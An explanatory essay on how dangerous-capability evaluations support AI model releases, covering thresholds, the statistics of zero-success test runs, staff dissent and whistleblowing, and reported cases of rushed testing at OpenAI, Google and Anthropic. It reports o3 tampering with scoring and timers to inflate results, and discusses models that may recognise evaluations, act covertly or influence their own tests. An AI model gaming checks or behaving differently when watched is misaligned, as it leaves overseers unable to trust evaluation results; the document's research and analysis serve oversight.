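# Whistleblowing and internal dissent by AI safety staff when evaluations are used to justify releasing a model

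## How evaluations support a release and how staff can object

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, might measure whether the model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a well-defended network on its own. Each company has a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a published policy that ties test results to decisions. The company normally releases the model with a system card, a report that summarises the evaluations and safeguards. Most people outside the company have little other evidence for judging whether the release was justified.

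The staff who ran the evaluations know how long they had, which techniques they tried and which results they would not rely on. Sometimes, some of them conclude that the tests do not support the release, or do not support what the company is about to claim about it. Whom they can tell and what consequences they may face depend on company procedure, their contracts and laws that legislators mostly wrote with other industries in mind.

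### From test to release

A release decision starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a company names in advance and at which it says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical threshold in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release, and at Critical it must have them during development as well. (In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI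 risk* (2026), the company was describing a safety review before each move from research to internal use to public release, and new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.)

A company can reword the thresholds it uses to evaluate its models. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company reworded its threshold on automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and revised its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons in between. The July edit settled a real ambiguity by specifying that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic explains that the threshold should mark the onset of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved hard to put into measurable terms. That may well be true, but an evaluator can tell whether a new model's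 results were already in when somebody proposed the new wording, while the changelog doesn't show this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the arrangement ultimately depends on trust because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time.

Staff then test a version of the model. At OpenAI, every covered model goes through automated evaluations, each with a preset score that would suggest the capability is present, and the company may add "deep dives" such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The scores depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, lists full elicitation as a shared intention. But in October 2024 Anthropic admitted, in an entry still on its policy change log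 (Anthropic, 2026), that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N sampling (letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt) and chain-of-thought prompting (having it reason in writing first). Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. An internal report recorded the gaps, and the public learned of them because Anthropic chose to publish a review of its own compliance. That same month, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

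A developer may also keep training a model after testing it, or release a smaller or further-tuned version of it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless someone, possibly the evaluator, has reason to expect a significant rise in capability.

Capability tests should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, as OpenAI's do, because the released model refuses many dangerous requests and a refusal hides whether it could have complied. Results before safeguards measure what the model could do for someone who got round them, and results after safeguards measure how hard that is. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, shows why a reader needs both. The researchers asked several models chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote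 the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 answered 70–75% of the questions correctly and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%, yet both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests. The two models look alike on refusals alone, but o1 would be much more useful to an attacker who found a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) or stole the model. GPT-4o had the same level of knowledge as o1 but complied with half of the dangerous requests.

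The researchers offered this as a proof of concept, and the models are long out of date, but the reporting problem was real. They compared company reports in early 2025 and found that Google had published Gemini 1.5 results only from after safeguards were added, while Anthropic had published Claude 3 and 3.5 results only from before.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges the results against the threshold. It receives the scores in a Capabilities Report and exercises "holistic judgment". If no automated score reached its marker, the group may either conclude that the model is below the threshold or ask for a deep dive. An evaluator may know that colleagues wanted a deep dive that was never done, or that a contrary result was left out of the system card.

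Vague terms make safety judgements easier to skew. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of a Google DeepMind argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). The reviewers found an incomplete main claim, badly defined terms and unresolved objections. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says one such term, "basic situational awareness", is loose enough for testers to design or interpret their tasks to get the answer they wanted. It rates the gap as moderate and says a better definition would close it.

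If the model has reached a threshold, or might have, the argument for release changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates the claim that a system is not capable of serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, from the claim that it is capable but restricted. Capability tests can support the first claim, but the second needs evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI's staff therefore write a Safeguards Report on how well each safeguard works and what risk remains, and the advisory group judges whether that risk is small enough. An insider may know how many jailbreaks the testers found in the final week and how many of them the engineers had fixed by launch.

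At OpenAI, the advisory group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide based on a periodic Risk Report and the internal feedback on it. They then send the report, the feedback and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

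OpenAI undertakes to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarise this information, and the reasons for a decision can differ from the advice given beforehand. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. It expects those employees, who can compare the two, to be able to object if the redactions prevent outsiders from assessing its conclusions.

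### Zero successes and a rule-out

If a model fails all 10 runs of a test that asks it to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, the system card can truthfully report that the company observed no success. But 10 failures don't establish how often the model would succeed over many more runs.

Let *p* be the model's true chance of success on a single run, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher success rate would make an unbroken string of failures rarer still:

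(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 runs this gives 1 − 0.741, or about 26%, so ten failures out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds one time in four. For 100 runs the bound is about 3%, and for large *n* it is roughly 3/*n*. Getting it below 1% takes 299 runs, and below 0.1% about 3,000. A 3% success rate may not be reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly. With 100 independent attempts at that rate, the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

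A rule-out is the claim that the evidence shows a model is below a threshold. "No success observed" is a much weaker claim, meaning only that the evidence doesn't show the model has reached the threshold. Ten failed attempts with no successes are enough to support the weaker claim, but not a rule-out.

More runs would not be enough to support it either. The 3% is an upper bound on the success rate of this model on this task, with these prompts, these tools and this much time. Suppose the same model would succeed in 40% of runs with better tools. The evaluator could run the original set-up a million times and lower the bound to 0.0003% without learning anything about the 40%. An attacker can choose a different set-up. OpenAI accepts the general point in its framework, which treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge later, but a lower bound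 cannot show that a capability is below a threshold.

That inference needs other support, such as failure on much easier steps of the same task, or a wide margin between the scores and the level of concern. It is hard to say how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to fix one. Increasing the number of runs also does not solve the problem of a model that behaves differently when tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations that include the possibility that the company's models are better at acting covertly, and recognise evaluations more often, than it believes.

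A company can also admit that it does not know whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. At that point it had not classified the model as Critical either, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic was in a similar position in biology, where the available tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). A company in this position can apply safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold, which makes the uncertainty much less harmful. If it treats the absence of evidence as ruling out the risk and releases the model without those safeguards,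 its evaluators have a serious objection.

### The courses open to one evaluator

In a hypothetical case, the evaluator who ran those ten attempts had four days and one basic set of tools. She asked for two more weeks, but her manager refused. In its draft system card, the company now states that it "ruled out" the capability.

She can write to her manager, the advisory group or the board to say that the sentence is wrong. This is internal dissent, an objection that staff raise inside the company, and it does not require her to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. Any OpenAI employee may raise concerns about violations of the framework or about its implementation, and may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic invites internal criticism of its Risk Reports and separately accepts anonymous or named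 reports of noncompliance. It promises to protect those who report from retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a worker because of a disclosure. Internal dissent is useful because it reaches people who can see the confidential data and change the decision, although they are often the people who made it.

Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. A staff member who takes her test logs to a government agency because she believes the release endangers the public is a whistleblower. The recipient can also be inside the company, so telling the board that managers are concealing a danger is both dissent and whistleblowing. A staff member who says only that she would have run more tests is dissenting but not whistleblowing, because she isn't reporting wrongdoing or danger.

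If she sends the confidential draft card and logs to a journalist without permission, she is leaking. If the leak exposes a real danger, people may call her a whistleblower with some justification. But the law often protects disclosures to the press less than disclosures to an authority, and an attacker might learn something from the logs.

She could instead resign in protest and give her reasons. Her duty of confidentiality normally outlasts the job, so she may be free to say that she disagreed but not to mention the ten runs. A non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticising a company even when the criticism reveals no secret, could stop her from saying even that she disagreed. Anthropic has promised not to let such clauses prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. By resigning, she also loses access to the results of the next round of tests.

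Staff can also raise concerns with outside evaluators if the company authorises the contact. Some companies let an outside body examine a model, or accept an embedded evaluator, who comes from such a body but works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. If the company has agreed that staff may answer the evaluator's questions, an employee can describe specific test runs without breaching confidentiality. The agreement may limit what she can discuss. For example, it might cover test data but not the argument over the release.

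### When the danger is legal

A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Whether any of these courses qualifies varies from place to place, but ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, so it suits the evaluator badly. An accountant who finds forged invoices can point to a law against fraud. The evaluator has found a company releasing a product after 10 runs when 300 would have been better, perhaps in breach of a safety framework the company adopted voluntarily, but ordinary law does not set the number of runs. She might argue that the card misleads customers or investors, but the company could make the card's claim true by changing "ruled out" to "no success observed" and still release the model on the same evidence.

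Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in the opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal. In the United States, they write, the law generally protects private-sector workers who report specific forms of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. They would instead protect workers who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and both California's SB 53 and a proposed federal act would protect some AI staff who report dangers, though they define the danger differently.

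A danger standard helps an evaluator who believes the model can carry out the attack, but it helps this evaluator less because she knows only that nobody has shown that it can't. She would have to argue from missing evidence to a reasonable belief in a specific danger, and her employer could reply that every run failed. Her position would be stronger if a statute required the company to follow its published framework or barred it from making unsupported safety claims. The words "ruled out" might then themselves break the law, and the older kind of whistleblower protection could cover her.

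## GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro: releases with short or unpublished testing

Like the hypothetical evaluator with ten runs and four days, OpenAI staff complained about the testing of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, according to Maui Now's *Schatz demands answers from OpenAI in controversial ChatGPT 'spring update'* (2024). On 12 July the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal also carried, that testers had compressed the Preparedness Framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

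### One week for GPT-4o

Much of the timeline comes from a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, the group responsible for these evaluations, who spoke to the Post anonymously. In April he saw that time would be tight and went to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team held rehearsals and put human evaluators in several cities on standby. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the model.

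Three people, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, said some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The preparedness representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that his team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, was the only named person who defended the testing. She said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future.

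Two former employees publicly made broader complaints under their own names, but neither described the week of testing. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had already resigned in February, described a pattern of rushed safety work before release dates.

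Both sides therefore agree that the tests took a week and that the schedule was too tight, but they disagree about whether the tests were good enough. The critics' case on that point is narrow, because the employees expected GPT-4o to pass. Like the hypothetical evaluator, the employees had no particular danger to report, but they were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

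The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour because a bad result could have changed what the company launched. But the plan could work only if testing revealed the problem within the week and the advisory group recognised it in the time left.

OpenAI published its evidence on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated the model "low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and "borderline medium" for persuasion. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed release at medium or below, so no rating was close to stopping the launch. OpenAI also wrote that it had run evaluations throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch". The single week may refer only to that final sweep, but OpenAI didn't say how long the sweep took.

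More than 100 outside red teamers, people who look for ways to make a model misbehave, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June, so some were still testing six weeks after the launch. The overlap is less damning because OpenAI at first released the model with text output only and held back other features for further safety work.

The results suggest that GPT-4o was well within the low rating in at least two of the four fields, cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI gave it 172 challenges from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep itself running without help, and all 10 trials on a selection of machine-learning engineering tasks. These failures would prove little on their own, but the model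 also wasted much of its time on simple mistakes, such as misusing software interfaces. The low ratings therefore look reasonable, even if rushing the tests into a week was a poor way to arrive at them.

Five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent OpenAI twelve questions on 22 July 2024. They cited the Post's article when they asked whether independent experts could test models before release. They also asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next foundation model before deployment. They did not ask how long the testers had been given. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company applied rigorous safety protocols "at every stage of our process". OpenAI also told the senators that employees had ways to raise concerns.

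Other lawmakers focused on whether staff could speak out. Senator Chuck Grassley cited the testing report in a letter about OpenAI's secrecy agreements, after staff had signed an open letter asking AI companies to let them warn regulators and the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how OpenAI handled whistleblowers and safety reviews, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

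### Days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its testers less time, though it had promised them more. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months, and testers had found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, called the change "reckless". The only critic City AM named was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

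This time, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relayed the complaint on 11 April, before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April.

The critics also objected to what OpenAI was testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some tests used earlier checkpoints, versions of a model saved during development, instead of the version to be released. OpenAI had also limited fine-tuning, a demanding form of elicitation, to older models. In fine-tuning, testers give a copy of the model extra training on a dangerous subject to see how capable a determined attacker could make it.

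OpenAI answered that it had automated much of the work and that the versions it tested were "near final". Both points are plausible, since software can run thousands of test questions overnight and a little extra training at the end may add no dangerous ability. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, and it helps less in finding unexpected problems. Only insiders could check how close the tested versions were to the released ones.

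OpenAI's system card for o3 supports part of the complaint about checkpoints. The company wrote that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and that METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had evaluated "earlier checkpoints". The card does not show that the released model was more dangerous than the tested ones. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of the framework's three fields.

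OpenAI no longer rated persuasion when it released o3. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that day that the company had just revised its framework and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low, so the o3 system card has no rating to compare with GPT-4o's highest one.

### What outside testers published about their access

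METR evaluated GPT-4o only after OpenAI had launched it. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the GPT-4o report 7 August 2024. The o3 report is dated 16 April 2025, the day o3 was released. METR was therefore evaluating models earlier relative to their release, even as people involved in OpenAI's testing complained of shorter testing periods.

METR said it had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini in "a relatively short time", in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI put the work at 15 days, while The Decoder called it a three-week evaluation. METR had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected the models to perform better with more elicitation.

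Even in this short evaluation, METR found that o3 cheated to raise its score in about 1% of its attempts. On one task, to speed up a piece of code, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, sometimes by altering the timer. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not think its results showed a significant catastrophic risk. METR also saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that such behaviour might not be visible in the model's outputs.

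METR had reported similar limits in its earlier evaluations. It wrote that it could not confidently set an upper bound on the abilities of o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. METR (2025) thought GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but said it based this belief mainly on its general understanding of current models. It did not consider its own evaluations, or the results OpenAI had shared with it, sufficient to rule those risks out.

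The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested a pre-deployment version of OpenAI's o1 and also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They explained that they had measured only some abilities, with methods that were still changing quickly, and that an updated version might produce different findings.

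None of these testers claimed to have ruled out dangerous capabilities. More time would have helped METR build better scaffolds for o3. It would have helped the institutes less, because their main concerns were the range of their tests and the state of the science. METR also wrote that testing capabilities before deployment is not enough by itself to manage the risk, so it was asking for more than extra time to run the same tests.

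### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the report had still not appeared, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) contrasted the delay with Google's public promises.

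At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering its safety evaluations and the model's significant limitations. It made similar promises under a G7 code later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments were voluntary, and the White House one, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, set no deadline for publishing a report after release. A late report is still hard to reconcile with the purpose of the commitments, because people start using the model without the information. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after releasing it.

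Nolan and Kahn did not need an insider to report this. They could see that a document was missing when the model was released, check that against a written promise, and question the company. Google did not answer when they asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American institute. Outsiders could also test the released model, although its safeguards might hide some of its capabilities.

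Without a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders could not find out which dangerous capabilities Google had tested for, how long the tests took or what the results were. If someone on the testing team had asked for a delay, the public would not have known, and Nolan and Kahn quote no Google employee who objected. The missing card is good evidence that Google was slow to report its testing, but weak evidence about whether it had tested the model. A member of the evaluation team could have said whether it had, but probably only by breaching confidentiality.

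A published system card can still leave out how the testing was conducted. The GPT-4o card reports the scores in detail but doesn't mention that testing was squeezed into a week, that there was a fallback plan, or that the advisory group received a warning. The public knows about these because people inside OpenAI talked to a newspaper.

### From short testing to an unsafe release

The complaints do not establish that any of the three models was unsafe. Neither the Post's sources nor the senators pointed to an injury or an attack that longer tests on GPT-4o would have prevented. To attribute a harm to the shortened testing, someone would have to show that testers with more time would have looked for the problem and found it.

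During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users speaking to the model as though they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." The company thought these cases looked benign but wanted to study how such effects might develop over longer periods. Its four preparedness categories did not include emotional reliance, so another month of the same tests would not have measured it. A long study of users might have, but no company could complete one in a week. If GPT-4o harmed people in this way, OpenAI's choice of what to test would matter at least as much as the time it allowed for testing.

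The best evidence that testing time matters comes from GPT-4. Testers needed two months to find some of its concerning capabilities, which a test lasting a few days would probably have missed. This is a single case, known through second-hand accounts of anonymous testimony, and testing tools have improved since.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model built to work for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that its existing deployment evaluations had missed. Staff noticed the behaviour during limited, monitored use inside the company. Evaluations designed for models that work over shorter periods may miss such behaviour however long testers have. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything.

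Haste is a fair ground for complaint even when nobody can show harm. OpenAI's leaders set GPT-4o's release date before they had the test results, which pressured the testers to finish on time and the advisory group to agree quickly. Held then promised more time for testing, but within a year testers said they had less. OpenAI may believe that automation makes up for the shorter testing time, and it could be right. OpenAI could help readers judge by stating in each system card how long the testers had, which version they tested and what they asked for but did not get.

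### Testing time in 2026

In July 2026, some testers still said they had far less time than before to study a model ahead of its release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share one capped connection to the model with other testers, so they could not run large evaluations. These are mostly anonymous recollections, and Axios gives no count of testing days across releases, so they do not show how widespread the problem is. They do match what testers said about o3 fifteen months earlier.

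Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows and limited access to the voluntary nature of outside testing. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios, referring to the companies. An outside tester who complains publicly about a short window may therefore risk being denied access next time. In September, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also described an imbalance of power between evaluators and companies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings tested. More testing time would only partly solve that problem.

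An order that President Trump signed in June asks developers to give the US government access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before they go to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary and 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still meet its terms.

Some evaluators would rather start testing earlier than have the launch delayed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, before its public release. In September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training. The announcement named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*), so testers could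 not tell from it how much time they would get.

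## Anthropic's use of staff judgement to rule out a capability threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both models did so well on its tests of AI research ability that Anthropic could no longer use the scores to tell whether the models were below a capability threshold. It therefore surveyed its own staff and used their answers as evidence that the models had not crossed the threshold.

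### Why the tests no longer settled the question

The threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI development until the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk stopped working. It also treated skill at AI research as an early sign that a model could do other kinds of research and act with little supervision.

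A junior researcher should manage most of the tasks in Anthropic's tests, so a model that failed most of them could not replace one. A model that passed might still be unable to do the job, because the tasks are short and self-contained, while the job takes weeks of planning, judgement and work with colleagues. On one suite of research tasks, Anthropic set the threshold at 0.6 and wrote that any higher score would need closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. In another test, its best attempt made a piece of code run 252 times faster, above the threshold of 100. But when it had to write a compiler, it passed 69% of the harder checks, below the threshold of 90%.

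Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that most of the automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the capability threshold with Opus 4.6. On the code-speed test, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic also disclosed that its teams, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results, so a misaligned model could in principle have influenced its own scores. The company thought this risk was small because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

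### What Anthropic asked its staff

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, kept notes and transcripts, and estimated how much more productive it made them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic chose 16 people from a wider range of roles. It explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people who use a model less also know less about it.

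| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | With three months of better scaffolding and tools, is it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher? |
| Line set in advance | Fewer than half say yes, and the median productivity boost is below 3× | None |
| First answers | None said it crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
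| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16, after follow-up |
| Estimated productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |

The cutoff for Opus 4.5 was lenient. Anthropic would still have counted the threshold as ruled out if eight of the 18 staff had said that the model could replace a junior researcher. For Opus 4.6 the company set no cutoff, saying only that it would expect many positive answers, across most or all kinds of work, if a model had crossed the threshold.

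Five of the 16 gave positive answers about Opus 4.6. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for instance by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

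### Testing the argument

The inference from these surveys to a rule-out has three premises:

1. Staff who use the model in their own research know whether it can do a junior colleague's job.
2. If it could, they would say so.
3. None of them said so.

The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In the Risk Report, Anthropic relied on the Opus 4.6 survey to support the broader claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field. METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication.

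Anthropic has a reasonable case that its staff can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. It argued that a fixed set of representative research tasks could cost more and reveal less than studying what happens when its own researchers use the model. Those researchers also know what the job involves, which a benchmark captures badly. But for Opus 4.6, staff had to forecast what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet. METR, which has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, doubted that people could judge this accurately, especially for a model they had barely used. The code-speed result partly supports that doubt, because a single experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing tools were holding the model back.

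The samples were also small. By the calculation used earlier for failed test runs, a result of 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to 17% of staff holding the opposite view. That calculation assumes a random sample, which this was not. METR considered the sample size a minor issue. A larger survey would narrow the range but would not correct a mistake that most of the staff share.

Employees who own part of Anthropic may prefer to judge that a model falls below the threshold, since the company can then release it without further requirements. It is hard to tell how much this matters. Equity could also bias people the other way, since an employee who has bet on rapid progress may overrate the latest model. Owning equity also does not keep everyone quiet. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, left before his equity had vested, according to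 NDTV.

Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of required safeguards) and told staff at the start that it was a main input to the decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not think it wrong to tell staff the survey's purpose, but thought the wording might nudge them towards understating what the model could do. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quoted a similar worry from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who did not expect the model itself to be dangerous but saw a "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

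The survey was also not anonymous, at least to whoever messaged the five respondents directly about their answers. METR noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

The best evidence against a culture of silence is that five people gave the inconvenient answer even though they could see from the form's title what was at stake. The follow-up is harder to defend because Anthropic questioned only those five. If some of the other 11 had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this by clarifying the question and asking all 16 again, preferably anonymously.

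One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

The survey's most serious weakness is that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought there was a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would have ticked the same box as a colleague who put it at 1%. Even if every respondent was honest and well informed, their answers could show only that they thought the model was more likely than not to fall short, and ruling out a capability requires much more confidence than that. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

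METR also objected to how the threshold was linked to the risk. AI systems could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. AI development might then speed up enormously even though nobody had been fully replaced.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a scientific field. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion but not the way Anthropic reached it, because METR drew on evidence that emerged after the release.

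### Anthropic's reply and its precautions

Anthropic had conceded much of this before METR's review. In the Opus 4.6 card, it said its case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model, placed the model in a "gray zone", and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold. It said it wanted to survey a wider range of staff, and it defended expert judgement as a method it already used for other risks. During the review, it gave METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the respondent who had not directly answered.

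Anthropic also limited the damage a mistaken survey result could do. Under the policy then in force, a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed strong security and a written case that the risks from a model pursuing its own goals were acceptably low. Opus 4.6 already had the security. Anthropic had concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it still prepared the written case, a Sabotage Risk Report, and published it on 10 February, a few days after the launch. It had promised such reports for every frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on subjective assessments.

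Anthropic had no full case to fall back on for Opus 4.5. It had written only a preliminary audit of the model's behaviour, though it strongly believed it could have made an argument at least as good as the one it had published for Claude Opus 4. The staff survey therefore mattered more to compliance for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.6, but it attracted less scrutiny.

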